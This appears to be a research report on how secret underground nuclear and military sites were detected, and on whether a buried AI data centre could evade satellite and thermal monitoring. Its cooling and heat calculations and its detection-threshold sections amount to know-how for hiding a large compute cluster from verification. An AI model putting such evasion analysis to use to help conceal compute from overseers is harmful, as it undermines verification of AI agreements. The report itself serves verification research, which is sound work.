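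That week the Institute for Science and International Security also published images of another underground site, near Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes at least four active tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and what looked like a store for explosives. The planned perimeter encloses about 50 square kilometres, more than twice the area of North Korea's missile base at Sinpung-dong.

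Once analysts knew where to look, they could quickly reconstruct the site's history from free Sentinel-2 images that had been public for most of a year. According to the institute's post, the satellite company Vantor went back through the images and found the first clearing of ground in early December 2025. A road followed in January, work at the eastern tunnels in early April, a spoil heap by the end of that month and work at the western tunnels in June.

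The site's purpose is as uncertain as Yamantau's was in the Urals. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Cook that the location and entrances resemble those of Iranian missile bases, but that it was too early to be sure. The Institute for Science and International Security also listed missiles as a possible use and said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Iran has built many dispersed military sites of this kind and very few underground enrichment plants, so missiles are the better guess for now.

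## What exposed these sites and what stayed hidden

The table compares nine sites from the six cases. Most dates of first known detection are the latest possible, because governments rarely say when they found a site. A few may be too early, because officials sometimes claim to have known about a site before they did.

| Site | Construction began | First known detection | Public exposure | Cue | Decisive signature | Existence; purpose; contents |
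|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharapovo | Late 1950s | By April 1971 | 1988 (the bunker network as a whole) | Unknown | Several bunkers with a large support area | Known; probably a wartime command post; depth underestimated until about 1983 |
| Yamantau | 1978 | By 1986 | By April 1996 | Unknown | Railway, highway and thousands of workers | Known; never established; unknown |
| Kumchang-ri | Unknown, by 1989 | Unknown, but images from 1989 show digging | August 1998 | Satellite images, according to the State Department | None from above; inspectors had to go in | Known; nuclear use unlikely, real purpose unknown; empty in 1999 and 2000 |
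| Punggye-ri | Unknown | Late 1990s | By June 2005 | Unknown | Seismic waves from the 2006 nuclear test | Known; nuclear testing; one tunnel reportedly ready for a test |
| Sinpung-dong | About 2004 | Unknown, by 2019 | 2025 in detail | Officials and press reports | Two drive-through missile shelters | Known; missile base; six to nine missiles (estimate) |
| Natanz | About 2000 | About late 2001 | August 2002 | Images and purchases, perhaps an informant | Open pit with two large halls | Known; enrichment; unverified since June 2025 |
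| Fordow | 2002 or 2006–07 (accounts differ) | Unknown; nuclear suspicion in late 2007 | September 2009 | Images, then human sources | Centrifuge piping, reported by intelligence | Known; enrichment; unverified since June 2025 |
| Pickaxe Mountain | Late 2020 | By January 2021 | 2020 | Iran's own announcement | Portals and spoil heaps | Known; centrifuge assembly, according to Iran; unknown |
| Isfahan tunnels | About 2005 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Three portals | Known; storage and small-scale conversion, according to Iran; probably enriched uranium |

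Five of the sites have dates for both the start of work and the first known detection. The gap was a few months at Pickaxe Mountain, one or two years at Natanz, at most 8 years at Yamantau, at most about 14 at Sharapovo and at most about 15 at Sinpung-dong. Analysts' attention probably did more than better satellites to shorten the gaps at Pickaxe Mountain and Natanz. Satellite improvements cannot be the whole explanation, because North Korea started Sinpung-dong after Iran started Natanz. When Iran announced the project at Pickaxe Mountain, analysts had already been watching Natanz, 2 kilometres away, for nearly two decades.

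### Existence before purpose

Foreign governments knew about the tunnels at Punggye-ri and Fordow for years before learning their purpose, and they may never have learned the purpose of those at Yamantau. At Kumchang-ri they settled on a purpose that was probably wrong. Natanz fits this pattern less well, because American suspicion grew from images and Iranian purchases at the same time. At Pickaxe Mountain, Iran stated a purpose before outside analysts had located the portals, and nobody has been able to check it.

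A state can also hide an underground plant inside a larger secret project. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* describes two layers of secrecy at Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex, the first covering the 1957 agreement with France that led to the complex and the deeper one covering a six-storey underground plant for separating plutonium. Foreign agencies took a long time to establish what Israel had produced. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, West Germany's foreign intelligence service could tell the chancellor in 1974 only that Israel would have had enough plutonium for four or five bombs after 1970, and in 1985 it still had no proof that Israel had nuclear weapons. American agencies may have known much more.

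### Where the cue came from

The cases only moderately support the idea that people tell analysts where to look. Officials and press reports led independent researchers to Sinpung-dong, and an informant may have helped expose Natanz. At Fordow, the informant explained a site that governments had already found. Satellites apparently discovered Kumchang-ri without such help, and it is unknown what first drew attention to four of the nine sites.

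Intercepted communications, like informants, can reveal a site before it is photographed. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, describes a Soviet nuclear site that American intelligence first detected this way. A U-2 spy plane photographed it on 5 February 1960.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) examines the four states where the IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency investigated mainly or entirely because intelligence agencies had tipped it off. In Iraq, it used special powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the Gulf War. The agency's routine procedures were not the main reason for any of the four investigations.

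This is good evidence that inspectors depend on intelligence agencies. It does not show that human sources matter more than images, because an agency's tip may have come from a satellite, an intercept or a shipping record.

### What building and hardening gave away

Analysts could often tell what a government was worried about from the protection it added. Iran's concrete caps at Fordow marked the shafts it thought were vulnerable, and its new barriers at Isfahan suggested that the tunnels held something valuable. But analysts were already watching both sites. The same concrete at an unknown site would have helped them only if someone had noticed it in an image.

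Measures that protect a site can also hide evidence of it. Soil and trees now cover the shelters that analysts used to identify Sinpung-dong. The entrances at Isfahan are buried, so analysts can no longer learn anything from traffic through them.

Old images were most useful for working out a site's layout. They showed the halls at Natanz, the shafts at Fordow and the bare shelters at Sinpung-dong before crews covered them. The Institute for Science and International Security also used geographic evidence to date an image of Fordow from Iran's seized nuclear archive to 2004 or earlier. American photo-interpreters were making similar comparisons in the 1960s. In March 1964 they updated two earlier reports on the Soviet atomic complex at Kyshtym with sharper pictures from the KH-7 spy satellite, which let them analyse what had changed.

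Images of construction were much less useful for determining purpose, which at Punggye-ri a nuclear explosion settled.

### The sites nobody has found

The table lists nine sites that observers found or owners announced. It leaves out any that are still secret, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate from it. The table would be the same whether governments had built only these nine sites or had built 90 and kept the other 81 secret.

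The record omits sites that are still hidden, which also makes discovery look faster than it is. Suppose a government began ten sites 20 years ago, and observers find five of them after 5 years and the other five after 30. Today's record would contain only the first five, with an average delay of 5 years, while the average for all ten would be 17.5 years.

Even an announcement may not expose a site. The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* reports that in August 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, Iran's nuclear chief, claimed that work had started on another enrichment plant. None of the Iranian sites in the table dates from that year. Salehi may have been bluffing, Iran may have dropped the project, or there may be a plant that the public does not know about.

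Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many sites remain undiscovered by comparing two independent lists of known sites. If defectors named 40 sites, and satellites found 20 of those plus 10 others, then the satellites found half of the sites the defectors named. If those 30 satellite finds were also half of all the sites, there would be 60 in total. But analysts tend to point satellites at places that defectors mention. This makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance, so the estimated total is too low.

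Baker accepts that the public would not know about a well-kept secret, but gives two reasons to think few nuclear weapons programmes have stayed hidden. A state that wants weapons for deterrence or prestige has a motive to let others know it has them. New leaders and changed incentives can also expose old programmes, as they did to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya. Of the ten states widely believed to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them.

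These reasons are fairly convincing for bombs but much less convincing for tunnels. A government can test a bomb openly without ever saying where it enriched the uranium. It also has little to gain by revealing a reserve command post that its enemies have not found.

### Studies of many facilities

Most of the broader studies don't measure how long secret facilities went unnoticed. Baker comes closest, with a sample of seven states that sought nuclear weapons while bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced them. The IAEA's standard inspections missed secret facilities in four of the seven: Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. They also missed weapons-related research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea. The first inspections in North Korea did reveal that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared.

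That is a poor record, but negotiators had designed those inspections to check declared plants, not to search for hidden ones. Since the late 1990s, many states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that lets inspectors ask for access almost anywhere. Baker finds no major failure under it, but only one known test, in Iran, where inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared locations. One success is very little evidence, because even a system that caught only half of all violations would have a 50% chance of catching the first one.

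The IAEA is cautious about ruling out hidden nuclear activity. In 2021, 132 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, and the agency's evaluation for that year was still unfinished on whether 60 of them had undeclared nuclear activities.

Baker studied whether governments could verify compliance with rules on AI, and he is fairly optimistic. He expects verification to rely mainly on records of where chips are, inspections, and mechanisms built into the chips. Satellites would help look for secret chip factories, but his optimism does not depend on spotting hidden buildings from space.

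A study of detection delays could start from Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, which covers 253 nuclear plants. It records when each plant was built and operated, and whether the state may have built it in secret. Its published description mentions no discovery dates, so a researcher would probably have to add them.

Other researchers have checked the accuracy of intelligence agencies' predictions about countries. Miller (2021) found that American forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons had become highly accurate by the 1960s because the agencies had learned from early failures. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, and finds that more information about a country's intentions did not alone make the assessments more accurate.

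In one of its examples, British intelligence expected in 1969 to give six months' warning of an Indian nuclear test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale underground test. It added that India could prepare a simple demonstration at short notice and probably hide the preparations for some time. British intelligence did not give six months' warning before India exploded its first device in May 1974.

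Kemp (2014) is more pessimistic about finding centrifuge plants. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* reviews centrifuge development in twenty countries and concludes that nearly every state could build the basic machine without foreign help, and that detecting a secret programme is "enormously difficult". If Kemp is right, the known plants may be a less complete sample than Baker's argument suggests.

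Some published detection rates are assumptions. Baker explains that the IAEA's 90 percent detection probability is a goal for noticing when a state diverts the most sensitive material from a declared plant, where inspectors can count and weigh it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), a mathematical model of secret weapons programmes, applies that figure to undeclared enrichment and infers that about 10 percent would go unnoticed. Nobody has measured a comparable rate for hidden plants.

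### Whether a few years are enough

Large secret works probably seldom stay secret for decades. As far as Baker could establish, every secret weapons programme that the IAEA's standard inspections missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. The Soviet Union had unusual control over travel and the press, and placed its nuclear facilities in ten closed cities, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in the CIA's journal. American aircraft and satellites still photographed some of its nuclear sites.

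Building underground also makes it harder to keep workers from revealing a site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists putting a facility underground as a way to evade satellites, and keeping the organisation small as a way to avoid whistleblowers. A builder would struggle to do both, since projects such as Yamantau employed thousands of workers.

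The longer a site exists, the more likely it is to be found. If observers had a 10 percent chance of finding a site each year (an invented figure), it would have a 59 percent chance of staying hidden for 5 years but only a 12 percent chance of staying hidden for 20. For some purposes, 5 years would be enough. Wasil and colleagues count detection as early only if it comes before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, so whether detection is early depends on how quickly the builder can finish and use the site.

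Iran originally planned to finish Fordow in March 2004, more than three years before Western governments suspected that the site had a nuclear use. If the plant had opened on time and produced enough uranium for one or two weapons a year, it could have produced enough for between three and seven weapons by late 2007.

Iran missed the deadline partly because construction of Fordow fell years behind schedule. The plant's detection had little to do with it. Supply was another obstacle, because a hidden plant can depend on another site that is easier to find. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Iran would have had to get Fordow's partly enriched uranium from sites that its civilian atomic agency was building, or from an uninspected supplier abroad. Natanz was the obvious source, and its exposure in 2002 made it much harder to divert uranium to Fordow unnoticed.

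Iran Watch, a website that tracks the country's weapons programmes, calculates that half of the 60 percent enriched uranium Iran held before the 2025 strikes would be enough for six weapons. A secret plant starting with that material would have much less enrichment left to do, so it would need to stay hidden for less time. Existing weapons need no production time. According to the National Academies, the most straightforward way to keep an undeclared arsenal is to move existing weapons to a secret site and declare that they never existed or were dismantled long ago.

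Late detection can still be useful if it comes before the builder has finished. In 1962 the CIA was slow to find the Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba but identified them before they were operational, which Good Authority argues probably improved the chances of a peaceful outcome. Baker describes a slower response under the INF Treaty, which banned American and Russian intermediate-range missiles. The United States publicly accused Russia of developing a banned missile about five years after the work began. Five years after that, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet Union's total before the treaty.

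Other governments also have to be willing to act on what they find. In *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*, Gilinsky argues that detection failures helped Israel, India and Pakistan escape international condemnation, but that detection alone does not deter violations. Natanz supports his second point. Iran equipped the plant after it was exposed in 2002, and was still enriching uranium there when Israel attacked it in 2025.

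## The power and heat of an underground AI data centre

The bunkers, missile tunnels and enrichment halls in the six cases gave off little heat, and as far as anyone has disclosed, heat exposed none of them. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a large cluster uses as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres, puts the largest it knows of, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts of IT power (the electricity the computers use, excluding cooling and other overheads). The underground data centres that companies advertise are far smaller, but they show how an operator can get heat out of a mountain.

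### Data centres already in mines and tunnels

The Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former olivine mine beside a fjord in western Norway, 700 metres inside a mountain and 60 metres below sea level. BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025), a reprint of a visit report by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, puts the capacity in use at 80 megawatts. A second phase is 120 megawatts, and the operator hopes to add 200 more on a lower level.

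Lefdal uses fjord water for cooling. According to Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month*, sea water at about 8 °C flows through 12 heat exchangers of 7.5 megawatts each and cools a separate loop of fresh water that serves the computers. ABB, which supplied the electrical equipment, points out that the mine is below the level of the fjord, so the operator does not need large pumps to lift the water.

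Very little of this is visible from above. The heat exchangers are underground and the site has no evaporative cooling, so it needs no cooling towers. When the operator connected the mine to the regional 132-kilovolt network, it put the transformers in separate halls inside the mountain. Mats Andersson, one of its executives, said in Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* that this protected the transformers from intruders and drones. An observer could still look for the entrances, the traffic and the power line, but a working mine would have those too.

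Green Mountain, another Norwegian company, runs a data centre in a former NATO ammunition store on the island of Rennesøy. The company's *SVG-Rennesøy* lists 23,000 square metres of space and up to 25 megawatts of IT power across six mountain halls, each containing a two-storey concrete building. Pipes bring in water from 100 metres down in the fjord, where it stays at 8 °C all year, and gravity carries it to a basin. The site has three separate grid supplies and standby generators.

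Tencent, a Chinese internet company, instead uses air to cool its Gui'an Qixing data centre in Guizhou, south-west China. The site can hold 300,000 servers, but only a sixth of them are in its five tunnels, according to China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023). The tunnels have about 30,000 square metres of floor inside a hill 100 metres high. Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou* describes five entrances, each about 15 metres high, and reports that Tencent expected cold outside air to cool the site for 70 percent of the year. The cooling units also evaporate water, according to *腾讯贵安七星T-Block数据中心*, a brochure from the contractor, Vertiv.

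If each of the 50,000 servers in the tunnels used 400 watts (an assumed figure), together they would give off 20 megawatts of heat. Removing that heat with air that warms by 15 °C takes about 1,100 cubic metres of air a second, which is partly why an operator would want such tall entrances. An analyst looking from overhead would almost certainly notice a site of 470,000 square metres with most of its servers outside the hill, although China Daily describes the centre as green and hard to tell from natural caves at a distance.

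The best-known underground data centre is probably Pionen, about 30 metres below Stockholm. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof runs it in a civil defence bunker from 1943, with diesel engines from German submarines for backup power. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) notes that most such projects reuse caves, mines or military shelters. Reusing a space produces little or no fresh spoil, so observers lose the sign that was most useful at Pickaxe Mountain.

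None of these sites is a large AI cluster. Lefdal rents space to many customers. One of its showpieces, the Norwegian research supercomputer Olivia, has 304 Nvidia chips and uses 219 kilowatts, less than 0.3 percent of the capacity in use at the mine.

Interest in burial revived after drones struck several Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf in 2026. Miller describes going underground as expensive and unsuitable for many customers and regions. Andersson, who was selling space in the mine, told Capacity Media that converting it cost only 40 to 50 percent as much as building above ground, and using an existing cavern does avoid a lot of digging. The Norwegian cooling method would work less well in the Gulf, where the surface water can be warmer than 30 °C in summer.

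These companies want protection and have no reason to keep their sites secret. If others follow them, underground halls with large power supplies will become ordinary commercial buildings, and observers will learn little from finding one. North Korea presents a more severe version of this problem because so many of its hills have portals.

### Getting 100 megawatts out of a mountain

Suppose the computers in a buried hall use 100 megawatts, about a tenth of the figure for New Carlisle. The operator has to remove all of that power as heat, plus whatever the pumps, transformers and lights give off. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity divided by the computers' share. Lefdal guarantees its customers a PUE of 1.15, so a similar site would give off about 115 megawatts. The calculations below leave out the extra 15 megawatts.

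Water is by far the easiest way to carry the heat. A cubic metre of water absorbs about 4.2 million joules for each degree it warms, so removing 100 megawatts with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 2.4 cubic metres a second. At 2 metres a second, that flow would fit through a pipe about 1.2 metres across, with another pipe to carry the warmed water away. The 10 °C figure is a reasonable assumption, since Engineer Live reports that Lefdal's fresh water cools from 30 to 18 °C in the heat exchangers. A 12 °C change would reduce the flow to 2 cubic metres a second.

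Although the pipes are small, the hall needs a large source of water. At 2.4 cubic metres a second, it would use more than 200,000 cubic metres a day, or about 80 Olympic swimming pools. A desert plateau could not supply that much, but a fjord, a large lake or a good-sized river could, and the operator could return nearly all of the water a little warmer.

Cooling with air takes much more room than cooling with water, because a cubic metre of water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat per degree. If the air warms by 15 °C, the fans have to move about 5,500 cubic metres a second. At 10 metres a second, that requires a cross-section of some 550 square metres, equal to one round shaft more than 26 metres across or about 12 tunnels the size of the portals at Pickaxe Mountain. The builders would need about the same area again to let the air in.

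The operator could make the shafts smaller by blowing the air faster, but the fans would soon use too much power. Halving a shaft's area doubles the air's speed, and the pressure needed to push air through the shaft rises roughly with the square of that speed. The fans would therefore use about four times as much electricity, which would also become heat.

Each cubic metre of water that evaporates carries off about 2.4 billion joules, so removing 100 megawatts of heat by evaporation would take only about 3,500 cubic metres a day, less than a fiftieth of the flow in the fjord method. But the water has to evaporate into moving air, usually in cooling towers with large fans, and the towers have to stand outside or have big openings to the outside. Their damp exhaust can also form a visible cloud in cold weather.

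Warm water can also reveal a site. A lake or sea surface loses very roughly 40 watts per square metre for each degree above its natural temperature, so shedding 100 megawatts would take 2.5 square kilometres of water one degree warmer than normal. That area covers about 250 thermal pixels in a Landsat image, and an analyst might well notice it on a calm lake. In a deep fjord, the operator could release the warm water far below the surface, where it would mix with cold water and might never warm the surface detectably.

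### Why the rock cannot absorb the heat

Miller gives a constant temperature of 53 to 55 °F (about 12 °C) for Iron Mountain's underground site in Pennsylvania, a former limestone mine that holds archives as well as a data centre. The cool rock is very good for preserving old documents but almost no help in removing 100 megawatts of heat.

Heat spreads only about 6 metres into granite in a year. This distance is roughly the square root of the product of the time and the rock's thermal diffusivity, which is about 1.2 square millimetres a second. Only the rock next to the hall would absorb much heat, however large the mountain.

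A data centre running at 100 megawatts produces about 3.2 million billion joules of heat in a year. A cubic metre of granite absorbs about 2.1 million joules for each degree it warms, so 75 million cubic metres would be needed to absorb that heat with a temperature rise of 20 °C. A layer of rock 6 metres thick with that volume would cover about 12 square kilometres of tunnel wall. A tunnel as wide and high as the Pickaxe Mountain portals would have to be nearly 450 kilometres long to have that much wall. The rock would also absorb heat more slowly in the second year.

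A normal hall would overheat almost at once. Even if it had 50,000 square metres of bare rock around it and all the heat went straight into that rock, the surface would warm by 20 °C in about seven minutes. By then the heat would have spread only a couple of centimetres into the rock.

An operator could store heat temporarily in an underground reservoir, but the reservoir would have to be huge. Storing one day's heat would take about 100,000 cubic metres of water, warmed by 20 °C, and all of that heat would still have to be released later.

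### The floor space of Fordow and a thousand times the heat

Centrifuges need very little power compared with an AI data centre. The 2,976 machines that Fordow could hold would use about 80 kilowatts, or less than 30 watts each, based on scaling down the estimate for Natanz. The 100-megawatt hall would give off about 1,250 times as much heat. Even if older machines, lighting and ventilation raised Fordow's load tenfold, the hall would still give off 125 times as much. Among nuclear plants, the closest match in power use is a gaseous diffusion plant, which would need nearly 70 megawatts to provide the capacity planned for Natanz.

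Computers need relatively little space for the power they use. Rennesøy has about 920 square metres for each megawatt of IT power. Green Mountain's *SVG-Undheim* lists the company's new surface site for AI at 76,000 square metres and 80 megawatts of IT power, or 950 square metres per megawatt. At those densities, 100 megawatts would take up 92,000 to 95,000 square metres, a little less floor space than China dug for Project 816, its abandoned underground reactor complex.

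Builders can pack AI chips into a small area. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate that a 10-megawatt facility fits in roughly 2,000 square metres. At that density, a 100-megawatt facility would need about 20,000 square metres, a third of the combined area of the two halls at Natanz. With ceilings 8 metres high, it would require excavating about 160,000 cubic metres, well under half the reported volume at Kumchang-ri.

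Lefdal offers liquid cooling for racks of up to 300 kilowatts. At that limit, 100 megawatts would supply only 333 racks, which would occupy 2,000 square metres if each rack and its share of the aisle took up 6. The centrifuge hall in the Fordow drawings has 3,250 square metres. The transformers, pumps and pipes would need more caverns, but an analyst who measured the spoil would find an amount normal for a command post or a depot.

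Liquid cooling also makes water the natural way to carry the heat out, since the heat is already in a liquid when it leaves the rack. The computers in a dense hall could therefore be far from any large vent, but the pipes still have to lead to a body of water or to cooling equipment in the open air.

### How Epoch AI works out power from fans

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's power mainly from its outdoor cooling equipment. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI first checks that a building is a data centre by looking for the combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation. It then uses images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less to identify the type of cooling, count the units and count or measure the fans.

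To turn these counts into megawatts, the researchers compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. To estimate the IT power, they multiply the capacity per unit by the number of units, then divide by a "cooling overhead", because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lights. To estimate the whole site's power, they multiply the IT power by the PUE at full load, which they usually take as 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other companies.

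One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard figures. The 14 fans have a combined area of about 330 square metres, or 160 square metres per 100 megawatts. That is much less than the 550 square metres for dry air, but still a large area to hide on a hillside.

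The close agreement with the permit confirms the capacity of the towers, not the power of the computers. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each working building there at about 79 megawatts. An analyst who put the towers' capacity straight into the formula would get at least 175 megawatts, more than twice as much. The extra capacity is probably a reserve for hot days and breakdowns. Even at full load, computers rarely use all their supply, and the average consumption of these data centres is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

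Epoch AI acknowledges that the product specifications allow the true capacity to be anywhere from half to twice its model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where the researchers had another estimate to compare, the model's prediction was between 77 and 118 percent of it. The model may be less accurate at a new site, because the researchers tuned it partly on the data used in this comparison. A better guide is their estimate that 80 percent of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

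Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. The researchers once mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for the same fan area. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, although one can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

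The researchers also use other evidence where they can. If they know how many chips a site has, they multiply that number by the server power per chip and add 14 percent for other IT equipment. They trust this estimate more than the cooling model. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they had six sources with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and they settled on 147.

Most of these cross-checks would be missing at a secret site. Epoch AI relies on news reports, company statements and the air-quality permits that American operators need for their diesel generators, and a government hiding a data centre would try to keep all of these from becoming public. The cooling model would also fail at a site like Lefdal, where the 12 heat exchangers are inside the mountain and there are no outdoor units to count. An analyst could multiply 12 by 7.5 megawatts only if they already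 knew about the heat exchangers.

### Two data centres checked against satellite images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how much ordinary optical images can add to what companies and utilities disclose. It covers one site under construction and one in operation, both above ground.

The first is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data centre, the same size as the example above. On 15 October 2024, Khazna said it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before was consistent with this, showing the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed bare ground where part of the foundations should have been, and in late August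 the steelwork still looked unfinished at the eastern end.

The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the company's timetable slipped in any case. In 2024 it promised to start operating in the third quarter of 2025, and by the following April it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026. Anyone tracking the free images could have seen that the original date was unrealistic.

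The second site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 200,000 AI chips and was used to test how well an analyst could estimate the power of a working data centre. Three substations were visible, and the local utility had published the capacity of two of them. The third was about as big as the larger of these two, so the analyst inferred that its capacity was about 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's later statements. Epoch AI's calculations from the cooling equipment were much less precise, giving a range of 200 to 500 megawatts around a published figure of 300.

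Colossus generated some of its own electricity with gas turbines. xAI had permits for 15, but photographs taken from an aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35, a number the company had not disclosed. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and by October a satellite image showed 12.

These results are encouraging for known sites on the surface but transfer poorly to tunnels. The study recommends optical images mainly for following construction, when the foundations can even show where the rows of racks will go, but a tunnelled hall is never exposed in this way. Its author also thinks that finding unknown large data centres may not be feasible, because the buildings can look too ordinary. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had gone further in late 2024, arguing that the number of chips, their type and their power use are all hard to determine from images. The Colossus estimates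 suggest they were too pessimistic about power, at least when a utility publishes some of the figures.

Thermal images might do better, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests trying them on working data centres. SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026, with the same 3.5-metre pixels as its first. The 550 square metres of exhaust shaft in the air-cooled example would fill about 45 of those pixels. Even in one of Landsat's 100-metre pixels, the exhaust would raise the average temperature by about 0.8 °C, compared with a hundredth of a degree for a vent 2 metres square. An air-cooled hall of this size would therefore be hard to hide from anyone looking at the right hillside, though a hall cooled by deep water might leave no hot spot on land.

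### More computing from each megawatt

The heat a builder has to hide depends on the type of chip as well as the amount of computing. Epoch AI compares sites with different chips using the H100-equivalent, which is the AI computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The measure counts only the maximum rate of 8-bit arithmetic, so differences in memory and networking do not affect it.

Epoch AI estimates that the Omaha site now has 237 megawatts of IT power for 199,000 H100-equivalents, and projects 395 megawatts for 904,000 in the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds while computing capacity more than quadrupled. The table compares Omaha with SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and a Chinese site that Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes as running on Huawei chips.

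| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, first building, 2024 | 79 | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| Omaha, three buildings, 2026 | 237 | 199,000 | 1.2 |
| Omaha, five buildings, projected for 2028 | 395 | 904,000 | 0.44 |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, 2026 | 221 | 123,000 | 1.8 |

The averages for Omaha understate how fast new chips are improving because they include older chips that are still running. The third building added about 111,000 H100-equivalents using 79 megawatts, or 0.7 kilowatts each. Epoch AI projects that the fifth will add about 401,000 using the same power, or 0.2 kilowatts each, a tenth of the figure for the first building.

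The 2028 figures are the least certain. In May 2026 the land for the fourth and fifth buildings was cleared but empty, and Epoch AI expects the buildings mainly because there is room for them. It also infers which chips Google will install from the company's likely purchases, since satellite images can't show them. The past improvement is better supported, though it also depends on an inference about the chips.

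The trend greatly helps anyone trying to bury a cluster. At Omaha's present average, the 100-megawatt hall would hold about 84,000 H100-equivalents, and at the projected average for 2028 it would hold about 229,000. A builder who wanted only 84,000 in 2028 would have to remove about 37 megawatts of heat, which would reduce the water needed to 0.9 cubic metres a second and the air shafts to about 200 square metres. Any limit that observers set in megawatts therefore allows more computing each year.

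A government without access to the best chips would benefit much less. Epoch AI projects that the VNET site will grow to 700 megawatts and 388,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2027, which is still 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If both projections hold, a builder using those Huawei chips would have to remove about four times as much heat as Google for the same amount of computing.

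## How large an AI cluster could stay undetected

Some researchers ask how small a data centre has to be before observers can no longer tell it from other buildings. Their work suggests that observers can find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody has tried to disguise them. Others count the world's AI chips and estimate that perhaps a million are unaccounted for, though these probably belong to many different owners.

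### The 10-megawatt threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a hypothetical international agreement that puts every AI cluster above a certain size under inspection. They conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

They base this mainly on cooling equipment, which looks more ordinary as a site gets smaller.

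| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Very common on commercial buildings |

A 10-megawatt site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is unusual. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. But 3 percent of the nearly 6 million smaller buildings is roughly 175,000, so an analyst would also need other evidence, such as a substation or rows of generators.

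Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has identified 137 in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts.

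The records also belong to the electricity companies. The records could help a government find a secret cluster on its own territory, but a government hiding a cluster from other countries could refuse to share them.

A 10-megawatt site can hold 10,000 H100-equivalents if each needs about 1 kilowatt, but that ratio will not last. At the 0.2 kilowatts each projected for Google's newest Omaha building in 2028, the same site would hold 50,000. With the Huawei chips at the VNET site, which need about 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, it would hold about 5,600.

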